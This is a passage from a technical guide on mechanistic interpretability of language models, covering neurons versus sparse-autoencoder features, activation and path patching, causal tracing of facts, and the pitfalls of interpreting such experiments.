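| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At five seconds per description, reading about 286,000 neurons would take roughly 400 hours for a single token. This doesn't refute the claim that individual neurons are readable, because studying one behaviour doesn't require reading them all, as the verb circuit shows. But even with readable neurons, researchers would be far from understanding everything a large model does with a sentence. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings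 are currently understood.

inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to respond, but the post has drawn no comments. Parts of the earlier essay do address these criticisms. Cammarata writes that weak activations mostly add related meanings, and that the exact share of clean neurons matters less than why things share a neuron. That is a reasonable defence of studying neurons, though it doesn't answer the objection about their number. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate next.

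### When to use each

Neurons are the better first choice for studying what the MLP layers of a recent language model compute. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, which matters in causal experiments because an SAE's error can carry part of the effect. They are also convenient for comparing a model before and after further training, since each neuron has a direct counterpart. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

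Learned features are still the natural choice for the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and for the patch and CLS tokens of a vision transformer. An SAE also gives a shorter list to read, though usually with a larger loss of accuracy. Google recommends SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents per token, whereas Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons in each layer. Learned features are also worth trying when the neurons that matter for a behaviour have no clear descriptions, and in older vision networks such as AlexNet.

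Neurons have the same weakness as SAE latents when used to detect a known property. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Neurons are an easy starting point when there are no labels for training a classifier.

When both neurons and learned features are available, researchers should compare them on the behaviour being studied. Arora and colleagues recommend including MLP neurons as a baseline for every new dictionary method. A fair comparison uses the activations inside the MLP, gives both methods the same number of units, and counts reconstruction error against the SAE.

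## Running an activation patching experiment

Activation patching is the standard method for measuring how much a component contributes to a model's output. Researchers need this measurement to compare neurons with learned features on a behaviour, or to test a description of either. They run the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. The component can be a single neuron or latent, a whole layer, or an attention head. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head copies its own selection of information between positions in the text.

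### The procedure

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model is good at this task. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. This check comes first, because there is no point in looking for the components behind a behaviour that the model doesn't reliably show. The experiment then has six steps:

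1. Write a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt with a different answer. Here the corrupted prompt could end with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes the answer "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (cache) its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered values.
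5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component of interest, and the whole procedure for many pairs of prompts.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, because a patch replaces the activation at one position with the activation at the same position in the other prompt. In the example, the second "John" is the tenth token, but if an earlier name took up two tokens, the tenth would be the comma. Wang and colleagues therefore used only names, places and objects that are one token long. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models handle damaged prompts, had to leave out every kind of damage that changes the token count.

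The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Researchers normalise it so that they can compare prompts:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −2.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after the patch. The effect is (2.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.8, so the patch restores 80% of the gap between the two prompts. The effect can also fall below 0 or above 1. A patch that lowers the logit difference to −3.0 has an effect of −0.2, and one that raises it to 4.0 has an effect of 1.2. The measure becomes unreliable if the two prompts have similar logit differences. If these were 3.0 and 2.8, a change of 0.1 would count as an effect of 0.5.

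These effects can add up to much more than 1, so they aren't shares of a total. Information often passes through several components in turn, and restoring it at any one of them can repair the output. Copying the final token's whole residual stream after the last layer always gives an effect of exactly 1, because the next-token logits depend on nothing else, so this patch is useful only for testing the code.

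*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is a recent example of the full procedure. It covers 160 prompt pairs and all 36 layers of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and counts an effect only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also patching some unrelated activations as a control.

### Restoring a run and damaging one

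The procedure above restores a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, they instead copy a corrupted activation into a clean run and see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these experiments answer different questions. Denoising tests whether a component's activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

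In one example, two components, A and B, feed a third component that produces the answer. In the corrupted run, A and B both carry the wrong information.

| What the answer requires | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | Answer fully restored | No change |
| Both A and B | No change | Answer lost |

When two components, A and B, can each produce the answer on their own, damaging only A changes nothing because B still works. A researcher who only damaged components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the answer requires both components, restoring only A changes nothing because B is still damaged, so a researcher who only restored components one at a time would miss them both.

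Restoring a component's clean activation can also hide the importance of components earlier in the chain. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when it receives both words. If both words are corrupted, restoring the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron recovers "Prize" because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution. However, damaging either one in an uncorrupted run stops the model from predicting "Prize", so the head matters even though restoring it has no effect.

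### What to corrupt

Patching can only detect components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both example prompts are English sentences about a gift, so patching a head that recognises English, or one that raises the logits of all names equally, will have no effect. Changing the corrupted prompt changes which components the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for the corrupted prompt, adapted here to the clean prompt with "Mary and John ... John".

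| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary and John ... Mary | The answer, and whether it is the first or second name |
| John and Mary ... Mary | The answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John ... Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob ... Charlie | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

Wang and colleagues used such variations to find out what information four heads pass on. They copied these heads' outputs from a sentence in which the first two names had swapped places but the answer was the same. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit, although that name was not the right answer to either sentence. The heads must therefore carry information about where the repeated name first appeared. When the researchers kept the position but reversed the information about which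 name was repeated, the logit difference fell only to 1.77.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because they narrow down what each component does, and more varied changes for confirming a finished explanation. Corrupting different tokens is also useful, because the choice of tokens can affect which components are detected. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to rediscover three heads that Wang and colleagues had found to copy the right name to the output. They detected at most one of the three when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every version of the method detected all three when they changed the first two names instead.

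Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This requires no second prompt, so it works even when no replacement word has the right length. But Zhang and Nanda found that noise and token swaps can give different results. When they patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the largest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with token swaps.

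Zhang and Nanda then looked at why token swaps and noise give different results. On clean indirect-object sentences, the three name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a token swap, they attended to the new answer in the same way. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the four position-carrying heads completely repaired the output after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only half repaired it after noise (0.49). Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information, so they recommend swapping tokens whenever possible. They don't dismiss all results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peaks. Heimersheim and Nanda add that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer correctly.

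### What to measure

Probability is easy to understand but distorts the size of effects. If a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit and the other logits stay the same, a probability of 50% rises to 88%, but a probability of 0.2% rises only to 1.5%. The logit difference rises by 2 in both cases, which fits the way components add their outputs to the residual stream.

Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's token-swap experiment, the original answer had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of two known heads that reduce the right name's logit lowered it by 0.022, which wasn't enough to stand out from the rest. When they replaced all the names, the probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. The logit difference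 revealed both heads in each experiment.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. It is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, but it can improve just because a patch lowers the wrong name's logit. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and "John" a logit of 12, and a patch that generally damages the model lowers "John" to 10. With a clean logit difference of 3, the normalised effect is 0.4, although the patch has not made "Mary" more likely relative to any token other than "John". Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem.

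The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's whole output with its clean output:

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the clean probability of token t, q(t) is its probability in the other run, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It detects changes that a comparison of two names would miss, such as when a patch makes the model output "her", but it also detects changes unrelated to the task.

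Accuracy is usually too crude a measure for exploratory experiments. A patch that raises the logit difference from −2.0 to −0.1 removes most of the wrong name's lead, but accuracy doesn't change because the wrong name still has the higher logit. Calculating several measures takes little extra compute once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest trying many and checking where their results differ.

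### What to patch, and what to replace it with

It is best to begin with large components. The example sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so patching the residual stream once at every layer and position takes 168 runs. Each layer has 12 heads, so patching every head at every position takes 2,016 runs. A researcher can use the residual stream results to choose which heads to try, then move on to neurons or latents. Even this can be too slow on large models, where gradient approximations provide a faster first pass.

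Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together when single layers have little effect. This can make a behaviour look more localised than it is. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, and found that the highest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may be working together, or the joint patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Because the result describes the whole group, Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

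Ablation removes a component's contribution from a clean run. Suppose a head's output is a single number that is always 8 or 12, depending on which name is repeated, and averages 10. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This removes the information about the name, but it also removes the constant 10 that later components may rely on.
- Mean ablation sets the output to 10. This keeps the constant part, although 10 is a value that the head never actually produces.
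- Resample ablation uses the output from another prompt, such as 12 where the clean value was 8. This is the same as damaging a clean run by patching.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and replaced activations with averages instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary examples would still contain the information that a name had been repeated. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a verb's position wasn't averaged with a noun's. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from another prompt to zero or mean ablation, because it gives more control over what changes and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

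### Following one path

An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it, so it can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to a chosen route. To test how a sender head affects a receiver, they:

1. run both prompts and save the activations;
2. run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head fixed at its original output, while the MLPs recalculate as usual;
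3. save the input that the receiver gets in this run;
4. run the original prompt again, replacing only that input, and let everything after the receiver respond.

For example, suppose A feeds B, with B = 3A, and the output is 2A + B. If A is 1, then B is 3 and the output is 5. An ordinary patch that sets A to 0 also changes B to 0, so the output falls by 5. If the patch affects only A's direct path to the output, B stays at 3 and the output falls by 2. If it affects only the path through B, the output falls by 3. The two path effects add up to the full effect because this example is linear, but in a real model they often won't add up.

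Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test whole explanations. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds a different input through all the others, and measures how much the model's loss changes. They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, for example by helping the model complete "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. Even with the right heads identified, the simplest standard account explained only 28.2% of their effect in a two-layer model. Adding paths through other heads raised this to 48.6%.

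### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, and identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. These make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. The main part of the circuit does the following:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, the four position-carrying heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
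3. The three name-copying heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The evidence for the last step is particularly good. The researchers calculated what each of these three heads would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average lowered the logit difference from 3.56 by only 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. This score doesn't establish that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. One of the missing classes is the backup heads, which take over when the main name-copying heads are removed.

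A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compare the results. The results stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the set of heads whose removal would make the results differ most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLPs do, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

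The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should make it err more often. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites later work that found circuits in larger models to be denser and harder to isolate.

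### Causal tracing of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", restored one activation at a time, and measured the probability of "Seattle".

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more near the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and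 that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

They also fixed the MLPs at their corrupted values while restoring earlier activations. The lowest layers then lost their effect, as expected if their information had to pass through the MLPs. Fixing the attention layers instead did not have a similar effect. This is better evidence for the role of the MLPs than the 6.6 points, which came from restoring several layers together.

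The exact location is less certain, because the original experiment corrupted prompts with noise, measured probability and patched groups of layers, and each of these choices can affect the result. Zhang and Nanda repeated it with 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they swapped tokens instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. GPT-2 XL answered 49% of these prompts correctly, which makes the test less clean than the indirect-object one.

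Later work still finds the same general pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site in all four models it tests, including models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. But it uses the same kind of noise, so it doesn't settle Zhang and Nanda's objection. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) instead measures the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. Patching can't show whether a location found this way is also the best place to edit a fact.

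### Patching models that process images

Images make it easy to align two runs, because two images of the same size usually give the same number of patches. Huang and Chang relied on this in their counting experiments. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies causal tracing to the vision encoder of a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. It adds noise to an image, restores one activation, and measures how much of the lost similarity between image and text returns.

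In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied five vision-language models with 3 to 10 billion weights. They showed each model a picture of a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered the second question correctly only 18% to 56% of the time, because they tended to give the colour in the picture. For patching, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They then swapped activations between the two questions at the last token and measured the effect with the normalised logit difference.

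Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect. When the researchers simultaneously zeroed the outputs of the heads that most promoted the switch between answers, 68% to 96% of the answers based on memory changed, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the picture did. The researchers conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need these heads to override it.

This conclusion needs some caution because patching had very different effects in the two directions. Copying one of these heads from the run about the picture into the run about the usual colour changed the answer 27% to 74% of the time, while the reverse copy did so at most 2.6% of the time. The heads therefore seem necessary for answering from memory, but no single head is enough to produce such an answer, although Lietzow and colleagues describe them as both necessary and sufficient. They also chose the heads by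 changing the question, which favours heads that respond to its wording. When they chose heads by changing the picture instead, removing those heads altered up to 40.6% of picture-based answers. That is still lower than the figures for memory, but the gap is smaller.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, kept the question the same and changed the picture. In nine models with up to 72 billion weights, they copied activations at one layer, chosen for each model, from a run on a normal yellow banana into a run on a blue one. Patching only the last token changed the answer from blue to yellow 0% to 1% of the time, while patching every token did so 60% to 84% of the time.

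The second figure is weak evidence about the chosen layer, because replacing the whole residual stream at every position amounts to running the rest of the model on the yellow banana and would give much the same result at any layer. The breakdown by token is more informative. In most of the models, patching only the image tokens worked almost as well as patching everything. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. The colour information was evidently still in the image tokens at that depth. Lietzow and colleagues probably succeeded with the last token because they changed the question and found their effects mostly in the second half of the network, where information needed for the answer had already reached that token.

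## How patching results can mislead

People usually run patching experiments to learn what a component does when the model runs normally. But patching interferes with the model, which can make the results misleading.

### Other components compensate

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small changes the logit difference on the indirect-object task by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so single ablations understate the importance of both groups.

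Researchers measure this compensation, called self-repair, by comparing a head's direct effect with how much the correct token's logit falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to that logit, which researchers can calculate because the residual stream is a sum. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made this comparison on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across several model families and sizes.

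Some self-repair comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. If one component adds 1 to the logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to two attention heads of this kind.

Another part of self-repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the rescaling amplifies the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit falls to 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

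Self-repair varies widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeds the original effect, so no standard correction will fix the problem. But self-repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, and the remaining loss is large enough for an important head to stand out. The risk of overlooking a head is greatest for moderately important heads and on narrow tasks like this one, where the compensation can be nearly total.

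It helps to report the direct effect next to the ablation result, and to investigate any head for which they disagree. To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads they already know about, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. A head whose removal changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.9 in the damaged one scores 0.8. A head whose removal changes the output by 0.9 in both models scores 0, since it was never a backup. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the method depends on already knowing the right main heads.

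### Activations the model never produces

Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, are always equal in normal runs, either both 0 or both 1. A later neuron computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), so it never fires in these runs. If a researcher copies only *a* from a run where both are 1 into a run where both are 0, the result is a combination that never occurs normally, and the neuron receives 1 − 0 and fires. If the neuron affects the output, *a* will seem to act through a neuron that the model doesn't normally use.

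Ablation can take the model further from its normal range. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text shrank the final residual stream on 91% of these tokens. Using the average output did so on 99%, and using zeros on 100%. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to that logit. Only LayerNorm came after this head, so the rise was a side effect of LayerNorm's rescaling.

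Results like that are a warning sign, as is an effect that changes a lot with the choice of replacement. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the LayerNorm scale at its original value, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. These precautions reduce the problem, but any patch that changes only part of a run can still create a new combination of activations.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests circuits more strictly than methods that fix the components outside the circuit at zero or at their averages. It checks every activation those components could take over a continuous range of inputs around the original. The circuit passes only if none of these activations moves its output beyond a set tolerance. This rules out failures within that range, but an input outside it could still cause one.

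### Where a fact is found and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing partly to decide where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that a Spanish university is in Sweden. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects predict edit success, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with how far editing that layer raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard layer to edit in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success,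 and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

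Tracing and editing may answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where a representation carries information about a fact during a run, while editing requires finding which weights to change to get a different answer. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the logit for "Spain". An edit that makes layer 6 add 8 to the logit for "Sweden" can change the answer without touching layer 16, even though the original fact was never in layer 6.

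This reply convincingly answers the charge that causal tracing found nothing. It also undermines a popular way of confirming a localisation, because a successful edit at the predicted layer is weak evidence when edits at most other layers succeed too. Someone who wants to edit a model should try several layers and measure the results.

### Looking for a variable inside an activation

Researchers often want to find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework makes this precise. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable affects the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's answer.

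For the indirect-object task, the algorithm could use one variable to record whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the name in the other position. On "Mary and John ... John", the variable is "second" and the output is "Mary". If we set the variable to "first", the algorithm outputs "John". The network passes the test if it also outputs "John" after the researcher copies in the matching activation from a sentence that repeats the first name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes.

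The variable may lie along a direction that involves many neurons, so there has to be some way of finding it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a direction v of length 1. If the two runs have activations s (the source) and b (the run being changed), the patched activation is:

b + (v·s − v·b)v

This replaces the part of b that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts v so that the patched network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. DAS can also learn several directions at once.

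### Patches that open a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction learned in this way can change the answer even if the model does not use that direction. For example, a network that outputs its input might have three neurons. The first neuron's activation equals the input but does not affect the output. The second neuron's activation is always 0, but if it were not, the network would add twice that activation to the output. The third neuron carries the input to the output.

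With input 0 the two neurons have activations (0, 0), and with input 4 they have (4, 0). Now run the network on 0 and patch these neurons from the run on 4:

| What the researcher copies | Patched activations | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 2) | +4 |
| The direction (0.71, −0.71) | (2, −2) | −4 |

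The diagonal patch makes the network output 4, as if the input had been 4, even though the network doesn't normally use these neurons. The patch works because the first neuron's value differs between the inputs and the second neuron can change the output. Copying both neurons' values has no effect on the output because the contributions of the two diagonal directions cancel out.

This can happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction encoding the position of the repeated name in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. They then removed the disconnected part of the learned direction and patched again. For comparison, they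 did the same in the residual stream, where they had independent evidence that the model carries this information. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means the model prefers the other name on average after patching.

| What they copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
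| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to an edit like ROME's. Edits may therefore work by activating dormant pathways, which would help explain why they succeed in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact.

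In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reveal a real fact about the network's geometry, since activations will naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a logit difference can halve without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one that reliably shifts half the logit difference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone.

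In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that such a direction may work only for that pair. Like other trained models, DAS has learned parameters, so it needs many training examples and a separate test set.

Their objection to the test itself is less successful. They report that in the three-neuron network, the direction of the third neuron, which the network actually uses, keeps only 20% of its effect once its disconnected part is removed. But it would keep its full effect if they rescaled the shortened direction to length 1. The misleading diagonal would also keep its full effect, because this network has a single output number and removing the disconnected part turns every direction into the same one. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP layer.

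Both groups got similar results in GPT-2, switching about 4% of answers at the MLP and 70% or more in the residual stream, but they disagree about what to call this. The −8% is the most useful figure in the table for understanding what the model normally does, because it shows that copying the entire MLP activation doesn't push the answer in the intended direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, as in the example with the diagonals. The usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such parts. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a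 larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On film reviews in a small Qwen model, the direction that DAS learned moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. When they changed the objective to aim for the real effect instead of the largest one, the results came close to it across fourteen models. Earlier in the network, ordinary DAS also produced effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A learned direction's score should always appear next to the score for the whole state, and any excess over it shouldn't count as evidence that the direction is a better match for the concept.

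### Several explanations can pass

Even without these problems, an explanation that passes a causal test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

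One study found 85 circuits in a network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, with every interpretation assigning a logical operation to every neuron. Different algorithms can also compute XOR, for example as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The study started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

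The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This suggests that a language model, which has to do far more with its neurons, may be less ambiguous, but nobody can count the interpretations in a model that size. In an image classifier with hidden layers of up to 128 neurons, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Those layers were also tiny, so this is only modest evidence about large models.

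A researcher who only wants to change one known behaviour can reasonably accept an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it predicts that behaviour and helps control it. Uniqueness matters more when someone uses an explanation to predict what a model will do in a new situation, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree there. The best response is to write down at least one rival explanation and look for an intervention where the two predict different results.

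The circuit found in a language model also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated search can return a different circuit when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind, and that rewording the prompts can change the circuit substantially. How well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour also varies sharply between prompts. The paper introduces a search method that reduces the variation between draws, but treats the dependence on wording as a sign that what people call one task may be several for the model. A circuit found with one set of prompts and one template is therefore provisional. Repeating the search with new draws and several wordings shows which components keep appearing.

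### When any algorithm fits

DAS looks for linear directions, but causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the task it performs. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.

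If every sentence produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can distinguish the sentences and supply whatever activation leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They matched Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task, to an algorithm for it with 100% interchange accuracy. They measured this accuracy on examples held out from the map's training, so held-out testing alone doesn't expose the problem. In a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

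The test becomes informative again if the map must be linear. Accuracy then rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which has exceptions. A more flexible map might find real nonlinear features or create spurious ones, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

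A sensible control is to run the same search, with the same kind of map, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores nearly as well, the trained network's score is weak evidence of what it has learned.

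## Tracing causes through a large model

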